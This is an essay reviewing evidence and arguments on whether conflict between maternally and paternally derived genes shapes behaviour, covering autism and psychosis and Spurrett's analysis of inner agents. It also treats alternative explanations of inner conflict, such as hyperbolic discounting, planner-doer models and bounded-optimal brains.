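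Studies of parents' ages have also had mixed results. Byars and Boomsma (2016), in *Opposite differential risks for autism and schizophrenia*, reported contrasting risks for the two conditions in the Danish data, while *Advanced paternal age effects in neurodevelopmental disorders* links older fathers to higher risks of both.

### Opposite or shared genetic risk?

The two syndromes provide a more direct test because they certainly involve an imbalance in imprinted genes. *Exploring autism symptoms in an Australian cohort of patients* compared 25 people with Prader-Willi syndrome and 19 with Angelman syndrome, aged 1 to 39, on a standard assessment for autism. The Prader-Willi group had significantly more severe symptoms overall, mainly because of greater social difficulties. The two groups didn't differ significantly in repetitive and restricted behaviour.

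This is the reverse of what Crespi and Badcock's hypothesis predicts. However, the groups were small, and other mental health problems in Prader-Willi syndrome may have raised the scores of older participants. The syndromes better support the hypothesis's prediction about psychosis. Adults with Prader-Willi syndrome who inherited both copies of chromosome 15 from their mother are unusually prone to psychosis, and they have two active copies of *UBE3A* instead of one.

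Other evidence comes from people with too few or too many copies of a stretch of DNA. *Genomic trade-offs* (2018) describes a region of chromosome 1 where extra copies are more common in autism and missing copies are more common in schizophrenia. Extra copies also tend to go with a large head and missing copies with a small one. Three other regions show a similar contrast between the two disorders. This supports the idea that autism and schizophrenia can be opposites, although extra and missing copies both occur in each disorder. But the contrast is in the number of copies, not in which parent they came from, so it could arise without any conflict between maternal and paternal genes.

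Studies across many genes have tended to find that autism and schizophrenia share genetic risk. The placenta is a good place to look for genes with opposite effects on the two disorders, because the evidence for conflict over growth is strongest there. *Prioritization of potential causative genes for schizophrenia in placenta* compared how placental gene activity relates to each disorder. The correlation between autism and schizophrenia was weak but positive, at 0.11. Both placental genes associated with autism also showed some association with schizophrenia.

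In *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders*, Keser, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined common genetic variants in 11 disorders, including autism and schizophrenia. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean that the same variants affect two disorders in the same way, and −1 would mean that they have opposite effects. The average across all pairs of disorders was 0.29, and the lowest was −0.11, between obsessive-compulsive disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Any opposition between autism and schizophrenia must therefore be slight.

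A supporter of the hypothesis might reply that a general risk of mental illness hides a more specific opposition between disorders. When Keser and colleagues removed a statistical estimate of general risk, some correlations did change sign. The correlation between major depression and schizophrenia fell from 0.34 to −0.81. But they warn that such a reversal needn't mean the disorders have opposing causes, because it depends on how the model defines general risk.

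These results count against the claim that autism and psychosis are opposites in general, but neither study settles whether imprinted genes affect the two in opposite ways. Imprinted genes make up only about 1 per cent of the genome, so any opposite effects they have could go undetected among thousands of shared ones. Standard genetic studies also usually ignore which parent a variant came from.

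Family and clinical studies raise the same doubt. *Autistic traits in unaffected first-degree relatives of individuals with schizophrenia* (2026), which also covered relatives of people with bipolar disorder, found that about 14 to 18 per cent of relatives scored above a common threshold for autistic traits, against 2.2 per cent of the comparison group. According to *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Clinical High Risk for Psychosis*, autism and psychosis may occur in the same person more often than by chance. Some of this overlap could come from the measures, since social withdrawal can count towards either condition.

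The hypothesis has found more support in studies of personality traits. *Losing one's religion* (2026) examined how religious belief and changes of faith relate to autistic traits and to schizotypal traits, which resemble mild psychotic symptoms. Most autistic traits were related to religion in the opposite way from schizotypal traits. The exception was a scale for fascination with numbers and patterns, which is meant to measure an autistic trait but gave results like those for schizotypal traits. The study compared traits and not the effects of maternal and paternal genes, so even without this exception it would have supported only the idea that the traits are opposites.

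### Ayers's case for psychology

In *How Genetic-Conflict Theory Can Inform Studies of Human Nature* (2025), the psychologist Jessica Ayers argues that psychologists should use genetic conflict to study human behaviour more generally, as a single framework for research on social relationships. She thinks they have already documented many of its effects under other names. In a popular article, *What do genes have to do with psychology?* (2024), she suggests that genetic conflict affects attachment between parent and child, responses to stress and personality, but acknowledges that much of this research is "still theoretical".

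The best-tested part of her case concerns growth. *Parent-of-origin effects on complex traits in up to 236,781 individuals* (2025) introduced a way to infer which parent a person's DNA variants came from without testing the parents. Among 59 traits and thousands of blood proteins, it identified more than 30 effects that depended on parental origin. In over a third of these, a variant inherited from the mother had the opposite effect to the same variant inherited from the father, especially for growth and metabolism. The researchers replicated 87 per cent of the results they could check in Estonian and Norwegian data.

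*Genome-wide mapping of common and rare variant effects on adiposity across childhood* (2026) used data from up to 25,779 Norwegian children and both their parents. Of 624 variants that affect children's body mass index, the 18 near known imprinted regions showed more parent-of-origin effects than expected by chance, while the other 606 did not. These two studies matter because they found the effects in the general population, not only in people with severe disorders. But they are about bodies, and although body mass index may partly reflect appetite, it doesn't measure how a child behaves towards relatives.

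Ayers's claim about attachment has much weaker support. In his reply to the sleep commentaries, Haig cites studies of how one-year-olds respond when their mother returns after a short absence. Babies who cling to her but also resist her tend to wake more at night, and babies who avoid her tend to wake less. He thinks clinging looks more like the predicted effect of paternally expressed genes and avoidance more like that of maternally expressed ones. But the studies didn't compare the effects of those genes, and the link with waking appeared in mothers' sleep diaries but not in recordings of the babies' movements.

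Ayers's reading of Prader-Willi syndrome conflicts with the kinship theory. She says the children's tantrums and anxiety make life harder for their mothers, which may delay the next baby and so bring the child more food and attention. But these children lack the paternal contribution that should make a child more demanding, so the theory predicts that they will demand less of their mothers. Ayers also explains the smiling of children with Angelman syndrome as a way to gain resources. If losing either parent's contribution can be said to make a child better at getting care, neither behaviour is evidence for the theory.

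## Does conflict among genes make a person inconsistent or divided?

Spurrett argued in 2016 that even if the kinship theory is right and imprinted genes affect what people want and do, it might not follow that anyone is inconsistent or divided. He accepts the biology, including some effects on behaviour, and asks only what it implies about persons.

Spurrett finds that Hamilton, Trivers and Haig mix several claims together. They describe conflict as something people can feel, as in an agonising decision. They suggest that it makes people inconsistent, and Haig writes that we find it hard "to make decisions and stick to them". They often describe it as a struggle between sub-personal agents, which are lasting parts of a person with their own goals and some means of acting on them. Spurrett leaves feelings aside because people may have inner conflicts they can't feel, and because introspection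 is a poor guide to how the mind works.

A person can choose inconsistently without having sub-personal agents, and the reverse is also possible. The two ideas are easily confused because many theories of the divided mind explain varying choices by saying that different inner agents prevail at different times. But two agents might reach the same compromise every time, and a person with no inner agents might still choose erratically.

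### Why opposed genes can produce a steady baby

The argument for inconsistency reverses the phenotype view. If all the genes in a body had the same stake in its behaviour, selection should give it harmonious dispositions. Since their stakes differ, the argument goes, the dispositions should clash.

Spurrett strengthens this argument before he answers it. Selection can act on inherited behaviour just as it can on any other inherited trait. Behaviour may even offer more scope for the conflict than growth does, because competition in the womb ends at birth and involves only the mother, while an animal may deal with other relatives all its life. He also cites evidence that imprinted genes affect behaviour, although the evidence for one of his examples, maternal care, now looks weaker.

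He thinks all this shows only that some behaviour would be different without imprinting. Similarly, a mouse embryo with extra all-paternal cells grows larger than an ordinary one, but it has one definite size at any given time.

He then applies the same reasoning to crying. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a baby's maternally derived genes would leave the most copies if it cried four units a day, and its paternally derived genes if it cried six. Both sets of genes influence the parts of the brain that control crying, and the baby cries five units every day. Its crying fits a single ranking, with five units at the top and other amounts lower the further they are from five.

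Five units of crying might not be the best amount for the genome as a whole. In Kennedy and Higginson's model of pregnancy, the best share of food for uninformed genes wasn't midway between the maternal and paternal optima. If the best amount for the whole genome were 4.8 units, this baby would cry 0.2 units too much every day and still be perfectly reliable.

Spurrett concludes that the argument for inconsistency uses "consistent" in two senses. Behaviour can be consistent with an outside standard, such as the corporate interest of the genome, or with itself. Conflict among genes is a reason to doubt that behaviour meets the outside standard. Haig's reply about consistent genetic biases conflates the two senses.

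This seems right, but it shows only that opposed genes need not make behaviour inconsistent. The crying example also makes compromise easy, because there is always a value between four and six. A choice among several very different options may have no midpoint, and some ways of combining rankings don't produce a ranking at all. And the baby cries five units every day only if the balance between the two influences stays the same.

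### What would make part of a brain an agent?

Steady behaviour could still come from a struggle inside the brain, so Spurrett also examines how people choose. He begins with Haig's imaginary fitness-maximising computer. A gene could add or remove one of the machine's preferences, or make one stronger or weaker. For example, a paternally expressed gene might increase the weight on crying, and a maternally expressed gene might reduce it. Any number of such changes would still leave one machine with one set of weights.

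Spurrett admits that the computer is something of a straw man, because behavioural ecologists often take no position on how the brain produces behaviour, and many evolutionary psychologists think the mind is a collection of specialised modules. So he extends the argument to any single system in which motives compete. Such a system might weigh losses more heavily than gains, or be drawn too strongly to immediate rewards. Genes could strengthen or weaken these tendencies without creating a second agent.

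A strong pull towards nearby rewards is a standard explanation of why people break their resolutions, so a gene that strengthened this pull could make someone less consistent. But it would have this effect whether or not another gene opposed it. Conflict among genes would explain at most why the pull was so strong, and the pull would in turn explain the broken resolutions.

Many psychologists think that two systems guide behaviour, a quick one based on habit and a slower one based on planning. These can lead to different actions. Someone who means to stop at a shop on the way home may take their usual route and drive past it. Spurrett points out that theorists usually treat this as a division of labour. Planning is slow and demanding, so it is worth using only when habit would go wrong, and sometimes it starts too late. The driver can therefore fail to follow the plan even though neither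 system has interests of its own.

Processes can push in opposite directions without having opposed interests. The body typically uses one set of sensors for temperatures above a threshold and another for temperatures below it. One set might lead a person to take off a coat and the other to put it back on, but both help keep the person within a safe range, and nothing in the body benefits from being too hot or too cold. The body may have two sets because they evolved separately, or because a nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate. Gardner and Úbeda (2017) exclude fine-tuning from genetic conflict for a similar reason.

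Spurrett counts parts of a person as conflicting agents only if they have incompatible preferences about the whole person's actions or use of resources, and some means of expressing that conflict. The kinship theory identifies genes that have incompatible interests, but not parts of the brain that have incompatible preferences. Trivers skips the step of identifying such parts when he argues from unequal relatedness to inner voices.

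Some uses of "agent" demand much less than this. In the interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha told Carroll that the word has a range of meanings. An intentional agent consciously tries to achieve something, which requires a mind. A minimal agent is anything that does something, rather than merely having something happen to it. In an example Okasha took from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat does something when it moves its paw to press a lever, but not when an experimenter moves the paw. When Carroll asked whether a volcano about to erupt would count as a minimal agent, Okasha said it might.

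If a volcano can be a minimal agent, a heat sensor can probably be one too, and the brain must be full of minimal agents. Finding another wouldn't help us determine whether the self is divided. Trivers's maternal and paternal selves, which argue and deceive, would have to be much closer to intentional agents. Spurrett's definition falls between these two kinds of agent, because a part of the brain might meet it without being conscious.

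Haig's account of genes raises another difficulty for the idea of two selves. According to Okasha's review of *From Darwin to Derrida*, Haig uses "strategic gene" to mean a group of copies of the same gene that affect one another's transmission because of recent common descent. If a gene affects how relatives treat each other, the group includes copies in several family members. The strategic gene that gains when Bob helps Maddy is therefore partly in Maddy, so a maternal self inside Bob could at most correspond to the part of it in Bob.

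### Parasites and proxies

Spurrett thinks it highly implausible that conflicting genes could build such a representative. Their conflict changes how active certain genes are, and such changes are unlikely to build a whole working system. The small number of imprinted genes supports his view, because building part of a brain takes a great many genes, and most of those genes would act the same way whichever parent they came from.

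But Spurrett concedes that imprinted genes might exploit systems that evolved for other reasons. Suppose that one brain system mainly produces behaviour that benefits the maternally derived genes, and another mainly produces behaviour that benefits the paternally derived ones. If imprinted genes can affect the size or activity of each system, selection should favour those that shift the balance. Spurrett calls the two systems proxies for the conflicting sets of genes, in the sense that one quantity can be a proxy for another in a calculation, rather than in the sense of a representative authorised to act for someone.

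His main illustration is Haig's speculation that maternally derived genes favour reason and paternally derived genes favour passion. Haig based this on the chimeric mice, with the cortex standing for reason and the hypothalamus for passion. The idea assumes that a region's influence on behaviour depends on its size, that each set of genes gains when one region has more influence, and that imprinted genes affect how fast the regions grow.

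The chimeras support only the last of these assumptions, and the one about gains is the hardest to defend. Every gene in the body depends on hunger and sexual behaviour, and nobody has shown that a larger hypothalamus would benefit a person's paternal kin at the expense of maternal kin.

Spurrett reads Crespi and Badcock's theory of autism and psychosis in the same way, as a claim that genetic conflict affects the balance between understanding people and understanding mechanical causes. A healthy person needs both abilities, and Crespi and Badcock don't claim that the conflict created either. Spurrett finds this reasonable in principle but doesn't endorse the details, and later evidence has counted against some of them.

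Even if proxies exist, they may not make anyone more conflicted. Suppose a planning system and an impulsive system would lead to different choices at one meal in ten, and the impulsive system determines the choice in half of those cases. A paternally expressed gene that strengthens the impulsive system might raise that share to 80 per cent. The systems would conflict as often as before, but the person's behaviour would be easier to predict. A maternally expressed gene that restored an even balance would make it harder to predict again. Conflict among genes could therefore affect which system determines a person's choices, and how variable those choices are, without causing the systems to conflict.

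A year earlier, in February 2015, Spurrett posted the abstract and outline of a working paper, *Intragenomic conflict and Intrapersonal Conflict*. He had reviewed several leading models of how the brain selects behaviour. In each case, he argued, genetic conflict either didn't predict conflict over what to do or would at most change the strength of a conflict the model already contained. He planned a more dramatic ending, suggesting that conflicting genes might influence behaviour in the way that "mind-controlling parasites" do, instead of by adding inputs to an existing decision system.

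One such parasite is a fungus that makes an infected ant climb a plant before killing it. The fungus bypasses whatever normally controls where the ant goes, rather than giving the ant a better reason to climb. In a baby, the equivalent might be a paternally expressed gene that set off crying directly, whatever the baby's other needs. In the outline, Spurrett marked the section on parasites as one he might drop, and the 2016 paper develops the idea of proxies instead.

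The parasite model comes closer to describing a divided person. Someone under this kind of control might prefer to stop eating and still eat, whereas a proxy changes what the person prefers on balance. But a parasite can often leave a ruined host and infect another, while an imprinted gene reaches the next generation only if its carrier or the carrier's relatives reproduce. Behaviour that seriously harms the carrier therefore greatly reduces the gene's chance of being passed on. It does the same to the rest of the genome, so selection would tend to favour genes that suppressed this control. The proxy model requires only the kinds of effect that imprinted genes are already known to have. Spurrett claimed only that both models are coherent, and left open the empirical question of whether any genes work in these ways.

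### Felt effort

Haig began with the fact that some decisions are hard, and Spurrett's conclusions don't explain that fact or explain it away. A woman might lend her half-brother money every time he asks and have no inner agents, yet still suffer over each decision.

The crying example also leaves this open, since it doesn't specify how the baby comes to cry five units. A car can travel at a steady 30 miles an hour with light pressure on the accelerator, or with the accelerator pressed hard and the brake partly on, but the second way puts more strain on the car.

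Haig's explanation depends on when the genes act. They might act only early in life, for example by affecting how many cells grow in a particular part of the brain. There would then be no conflict between them for an adult to feel when making a decision. For genetic conflict to explain the effort of a decision, the products of the opposed genes would probably have to counteract each other while the person was deciding.

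No experiment has shown that conflict among genes makes people inconsistent or divided. In the milk test, mice without paternal *Grb10* took about as long as normal mice to settle into stable choices. Even if gene products have opposing effects in the brain, a person might not feel them. The brain constantly balances opposing signals, such as those about heat and cold, mostly without any sense of struggle.

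### Waste and exaggerated signals

Spurrett allows that conflict over behaviour could be wasteful, as the conflict between *Igf2* and *Igf2r* is. One gene's product might increase crying and another's might cancel the increase, using energy without changing how much the baby cries. He thinks the baby would still have a single tendency to cry.

But strong opposition might make that tendency less steady. Suppose the baby would cry five units without either gene. One gene adds a unit, the other removes a unit, and each effect varies independently by about 10 per cent from day to day. Crying will then be within 0.14 units of five on about two days in three. If the conflict escalates until one gene adds 20 units and the other removes 20, the average is still five, but with the same 10 per cent variation, crying will be between about two and eight units on two days in three.

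This would partly support Haig, because conflict among genes would have made behaviour erratic, much as he suggests that competing genetic influences make babies' sleep disorderly. But a baby whose crying varies at random around five units doesn't have two sets of goals. Large swings would also usually be bad for both sets of genes, so selection on both would favour anything that made the swings smaller. And biologists have good evidence that genes have strong opposed effects on the growth of the fetus, but not on any human choice.

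Haig's idea about exaggerated hunger signals comes closer to describing a conflict between two parties, because the source of the signal and the brain that receives it would benefit different sets of genes.

But any escalation between the signal and the response would take place over many generations, as new alleles replace old ones. In any one infant, the signal might be strong and the response weak throughout its life, without either changing in reaction to the other. The source of the signal would then be a proxy in Spurrett's sense. To be an agent, it would need to do more, such as signal harder whenever the brain responded less. Even that wouldn't be enough, because hunger normally grows when a baby goes unfed, and this benefits all the baby's genes. Researchers would also have to show that the adjustment benefited one set of genes at the expense of the other.

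### Control that changes with circumstances

The stronger claim is most likely to be true if the balance between the two sets of genes keeps changing. The activity of imprinted genes varies by cell type, and parts of the brain vary in activity over time, so one set of genes might influence behaviour more in some circumstances than in others.

Conflict among genes doesn't automatically make a person inconsistent. A baby that cries six units when its mother is close and four when she is away is following a stable rule. A child whose appetite changes at age three isn't being inconsistent either. A clearer case of inconsistency would be someone who reversed a choice although nothing about the options had changed.

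Suppose Bob's maternally derived genes influence him more in the morning and his paternally derived genes influence him more in the evening. Each morning he takes something worth 3 from Paddy, his father's child, and gives it to Maddy, his mother's child. Each evening he takes it from Maddy and returns it to Paddy. Each transfer reduces Bob's own reproduction by 1. The table uses the same relatedness as the earlier examples with Bob.

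| What Bob does | Effect on maternally derived genes | Effect on paternally derived genes | Effect on uninformed genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning transfer only | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Evening transfer only | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Both transfers | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The morning transfer raises the result for the maternally derived genes from 0 to +0.5 if the evening transfer never happens, and from −2.5 to −2 if it always does. Selection on these genes therefore favours the morning transfer in either case. By the same reasoning, selection on the paternally derived genes favours the evening transfer. Both sets of genes would do better if Bob made neither transfer than if he made both, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Haig described.

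Bob's behaviour would be inconsistent in an ordinary sense, because he undoes his own choice every day. By night Maddy and Paddy have what they started with, and he has lost 2. Conflict among his genes would explain why he does this. To behave this way, he would need only a preference between his half-siblings that depends on the time of day, not two selves.

Spurrett's argument allows for such a case, because he shows only that conflict among genes doesn't by itself imply inconsistency. Conflict combined with shifting control could still produce it. But the biological conditions are demanding. The two sets of genes would have to gain influence at different times, and the effect would have to escape suppression even though uninformed genes, which make up most of the genome, lose whenever Bob makes a transfer. No known imprinted gene works like this.

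The idea can at least be tested. If people's choices shift in this way, they should change their minds more often about relatives on one side of the family than about relatives who are equally close through both parents. A study would have to allow for how well people know each relative, which could also affect how often they change their minds.

### Haig's arbiter and Okasha's unity of purpose

Haig commented on drafts of Spurrett's paper but doesn't appear to have published a reply. He had addressed a closely related question shortly before, in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014). There he accepts that biologists can treat an organism as an optimiser when the same outcome is best for all its genes. But in dealings with kin, different outcomes are often best for different genes, because relatives share some genes and not others.

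Alan Grafen handled disagreement among genes by treating an individual's interests as those of the largest group of genes with the same interests. Haig objects that imprinting and the reshuffling of genes divide the genome into factions, and that in some dealings with kin no faction may predominate. He suggests thinking of the organism as an arbiter among competing interests.

An arbiter considers several claims and gives one decision. This comparison is much closer to Spurrett's account than to Trivers's two selves, since a person could settle every dispute in the same way and so be consistent. It is less clear what the arbiter would be. If Bob's behaviour is just the sum of his genes' contributions, there is no arbiter. The comparison would fit better if the brain had evolved a way to settle these conflicts, such as the exchange of favours that Haig imagined between Bob's two sets of genes.

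Haig's objection to Grafen also affects one of Spurrett's conclusions. Spurrett says that conflict among genes can make behaviour depart from what would best serve the genome as a whole. But if no faction of genes predominates, there may be no single best outcome for behaviour to depart from. Spurrett seems aware of this, since he refers to such an outcome only to the extent that specifying one is meaningful. His argument about self-consistency isn't affected, because the baby that cries five units every day is reliable whether or not any amount of crying is best for its whole genome.

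Okasha has a chapter on this subject, "Internal Conflict in Genomes and in Persons", in Ågren and Patten's 2025 collection. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued in his earlier book on agency that organisms are the main examples of biological agents because, unlike genes or groups, they generally show unity of purpose.

An organism can make consistent choices without having a single purpose. If genes with different interests have pushed a baby's crying in opposite directions, its crying doesn't wholly serve one evolutionary goal, even if the baby cries the same amount every day. Haig could therefore be right that genetic conflict threatens the idea of an organism as a unified agent in Okasha's sense, but such conflict gives no general reason to expect people's choices to be inconsistent.

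## Can inner conflict arise without any conflict among genes?

Several theories predict that people would feel torn or go back on their decisions even if all their genes had the same interests, which limits how strongly inner conflict can support the idea that genetic conflict shaped the mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of people having inner conflicts is 99 per cent if genetic conflict shaped the mind and 95 per cent if it didn't. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then learned that people do have inner conflicts, should raise the probability that genetic conflict shaped the mind only from 50 to 51 per cent. Spurrett accepts that inner conflict has other possible explanations but leaves them out of his assessment.

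### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in his book *Picoeconomics* (1992), explains much inner conflict by how people value delayed rewards. A reward usually counts for less the longer the wait. In Ainslie's account, its present value follows a hyperbola:

*V* = *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a woman can choose between a reward of 50 on a certain day and a reward of 100 five days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, she values it at 50 ÷ 11, or about 4.5, and the larger one at 100 ÷ 16, or about 6.3, so she plans to wait. Once the smaller reward is available, she values it at 50 and the larger one at 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7, so she takes the smaller one.

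Economists more often assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. The table compares the two, using a loss of 10 per cent a day for the exponential case.

| Days until smaller reward | Smaller (hyperbolic) | Larger (hyperbolic) | Smaller (exponential) | Larger (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
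| 1 | 25 | 14.3 | 45 | 53.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 59 |

A person who discounts exponentially prefers the larger reward throughout. Under hyperbolic discounting, the person switches to the smaller reward four days before it arrives, because an extra five days matters much more when the wait starts now than when it starts next week.

The woman's earlier and later preferences are opposed, and each can affect what she does. While she still prefers the larger reward, she might ask a friend to hold the money so she can't get it early. Four days before the smaller reward, she may look for a way around the arrangement.

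Ainslie also uses the curve to explain willpower. Three days before the smaller reward, the woman values it at 12.5 and the larger one at 11.1. But suppose she expects to face the same choice ten days later, and believes she will do then whatever she does now. Taking the smaller reward both times is then worth about 16.1 to her in total, and waiting both times about 16.4, so she waits. If she finds an excuse to treat today as an exception, she compares only the current pair of rewards and takes the smaller one.

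A single way of valuing rewards can therefore lead someone to break resolutions, bargain with themselves and try to restrict their own future choices. This conflict doesn't require lasting inner agents, and Spurrett notes that Ainslie criticises theories that rely on them. It doesn't require opposed genes either, since a habit of taking the smaller reward could be equally bad for every gene the woman carries.

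### A planner and a doer

In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modeled a person as a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present period.

Suppose someone has 100 units of money to last two months, and each month's satisfaction is the square root of the amount spent. The first month's doer would spend everything, for a satisfaction of 10 in the first month and none in the second. The planner would spend 50 each month, for a total satisfaction of about 14.1. The planner can get closer to that result by making overspending less pleasant, perhaps through guilt, or by putting some of the money where the doer can't reach it.

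Spurrett calls this model explicitly conflictual but points out that the conflict is over time horizons, not kinship. The planner and the doers have opposed goals even if every gene in the person would benefit from the same spending plan.

A brain-imaging study seemed to support a division of this kind. Researchers from four universities scanned people as they chose between small immediate rewards and larger later ones, and found two brain areas that appeared to compete for control (Harvard Gazette, 2004). Jonathan Cohen, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Study: Brain battles itself to delay gratification* that different neural systems "evolved to solve different types of problems" and that they can compete or cooperate.

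The scans are weak evidence for a planner and a doer with separate goals. They show which areas are active during a choice, but not what each area would make the person do if it alone controlled the choice. Two areas could be active because they estimate the value of the same options in different ways.

Recordings from individual nerve cells suggest that the brain may combine competing goals rather than let one win. Baylor College of Medicine describes a study in which 19 patients, whose doctors were monitoring their brains for epilepsy, used a joystick to chase targets that differed in speed and value. The researchers concluded that the brain blended simpler strategies, each directed at one goal, and kept adjusting the weight given to each. Someone whose brain works this way could have several competing goals and still move smoothly along a compromise path.

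### Habit and planning

Theories with a fast habitual system and a slow planning system usually describe a division of labour between the two. Experimenters can test which system is in control by changing the value of a reward. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. If the planning system is in control, the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, because it expects food it no longer likes. If the habitual system is in control, which is more likely after long training, the rat keeps pressing for a while.

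Habit and planning can disagree even if both serve the same end. Suppose habit leads to the wrong action 5 per cent of the time, each mistake results in a loss of 10 units, and planning is always right but takes time and energy worth 1 unit. The average loss from habit is 0.5 units per action, so habit is the better choice. Planning becomes worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake rises above 10 per cent. A person with the best possible arrangement would therefore still sometimes type an old password while knowing that it has changed.

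People also mix quick rules with careful calculation when they have one clear aim. *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* reports that participants who had to avoid starvation in a virtual environment combined rules of thumb with the best possible policy. Their brain activity was related to how far the two differed. Such a difference could make a decision harder, but it concerns only how to avoid starving.

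David Eagleman makes a similar point in Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, describing the brain as a representative democracy of parties "who all believe they know the right way to solve the problem". Haig's explanation, however, requires the parties to disagree about which problem to solve.

### How one purpose can produce conflicting parts

Haig's argument from indecision depends on the claim that a mind built for a single purpose would have no reason to struggle. Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger challenged that claim.

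Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, mathematically analysed systems that have a single purpose but face physiological limits on how they make decisions. They found that the best possible system within those limits can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Natural selection can therefore produce conflict among the parts even if it acts only on how well the whole performs.

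A hypothetical animal helps to show how this is possible. The animal has to decide whether to approach food when a predator is nearby. The right decision depends on its hunger, its distance from the food and its distance from the predator. If each of these has ten levels, a brain that stored the best response to every combination would need 1,000 entries. A brain with separate feeding and fear parts could need only 30. The feeding part would have ten entries for hunger and ten for the distance to the food, and the fear part would have ten for the distance to the predator. The animal would approach if the feeding part's total were higher and flee if the fear part's were.

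Suppose hunger contributes 4, the food contributes 3 and the predator contributes 6. The animal approaches, because hunger and food add up to 7. If the predator comes closer and its contribution rises to 8, the animal flees. The feeding part always pushes the animal towards the food and the fear part always pushes it away, so an animal controlled by either part alone would soon be eaten or starve. But selection has set the strength of both parts to keep the whole animal alive. If the animal's brain has room for only 30 entries, this two-part design might be the best available.

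A brain that only adds up separate pushes will also make some mistakes repeatedly. Extreme hunger might leave the animal too weak to outrun a predator, in which case it should be bolder when the predator is far away and more cautious when the predator is close. This brain can't do that, because it can't make the effect of hunger depend on the predator's distance. In *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (2008), Livnat and Pippenger showed that the problem is more general. They modelled networks with many components and found that, for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on complexity, even the best decision-maker possible within those limits makes systematic mistakes.

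The feeding and fear parts have opposed goals if a part's goal is whatever it pushes the animal to do, but the same goal if a part's goal is the outcome that explains why it evolved. This is because the same genes benefit from both parts. Haig's explanation requires goals that differ in the second sense. Livnat and Pippenger show that his inner agents with different agendas could exist even if their goals in that sense were the same.

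The result shows only what is possible, but it removes the main reason for thinking that only opposed interests could explain inner conflict. It doesn't show that human brains are close to the best design, or that people would feel a conflict of this kind.

In *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, Humphrys explores a related computing design in which each agent has its own rewards. He asks how the agents could organise themselves sensibly without a reward for the whole system. In his starting arrangement, one agent takes control when dirt is visible, and another, whose expected contribution is smaller, takes control when only the plug is visible.

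Competition between brain systems might even produce the exaggerated signals that Haig proposed as a result of genetic conflict. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems, each with private information about how much it needs. If a coordinator divided 100 units in proportion to what each system requested, two systems that needed 60 and 70 would get about 46 and 54. By requesting 90 instead, the first could raise its share to about 56. The coordinator would then do better to discount large requests, and the brain would contain strong signals with weak effects. The model assumes that the systems compete, so it doesn't explain why selection would have built systems that overstate their needs.

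### Why selection might leave inner conflict in place

Even if selection could remove a conflict between parts of the brain, doing so might add little to fitness. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two ways of building a decision-maker from three modules. In the first, all the modules are connected, so a harmful mutation in any of them affects what the individual does. In the second, two separate modules each output an action, and a third selects whichever is closer to its own output.

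Suppose the best action is 10. One module proposes 10, a second has a mutation and proposes 14, and a third picks whichever proposal is closer to its own estimate, which is slightly wrong at 11. It picks 10, so the individual acts correctly despite both errors. Selection can't remove the mutation while it has no effect on behaviour, so such mutations accumulate.

Bisin and Iantchev found that, in a stable environment, a population with separate advisers always grows faster in the long run than one with fully connected modules. Much of the faster-growing population has internal conflict, yet nearly all its members behave the same way. When the environment varies in ways that individuals can't detect, conflict can even be useful. It makes individuals behave differently, so an unexpected change is less likely to harm all of them.

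The model leaves out almost all genetic conflict. It assumes that individuals mate with others of the same type, which avoids the complications of sexual reproduction, and relatedness plays no part. But its "internal conflict" means only that two modules recommend different actions. A module that recommends 14 because of a mutation gives the wrong action for serving the individual, which is a much weaker kind of conflict than a difference in goals.

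Inconsistent choices don't require separate modules either. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that such choices reflect a trade-off between how precisely the brain represents values and how much energy that precision uses. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 11, and the brain's estimate of each varies at random with a standard deviation of 2. The person will choose the worse option about 36 per cent of the time. Halving the standard deviation would reduce this to about 24 per cent, but the average gain would be only 0.12 units per choice, which may be worth less than the extra energy. If the options were worth 10 and 20, the person would almost never choose the worse one.

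This explains why people vary in their choices between similar options, but not why they agonise over them. Haig asked whether the effort of deciding just reflects how complex the problem is. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* links longer deliberation in animals to more complex choices, which supports that possibility. Complexity can't fully explain the effort in people, because some of the hardest decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage, are simple to describe. But long deliberation alone isn't evidence of rival interests, because complexity could also cause it.

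### Old tendencies and learned aims

Some inner conflict may arise because people no longer live in the conditions in which their tendencies evolved. Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between the information a mental system evolved to process and the information it now processes. The system for recognising faces, for instance, also responds to caricatures and to objects that look like faces.

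Similarly, a strong taste for sugar would have been useful when sweet food was rare, but it now leads people to eat more than is good for them. Someone who knows this may want to stop and find it hard. The maternally and paternally derived genes could all lose equally from the resulting illness. Bisin and Iantchev describe economic models that treat conflict between multiple selves as a remnant of choice problems our ancestors faced. Mismatch causes inner conflict only if some other part of the mind also registers the harm, since a person who overeats happily has no such conflict.

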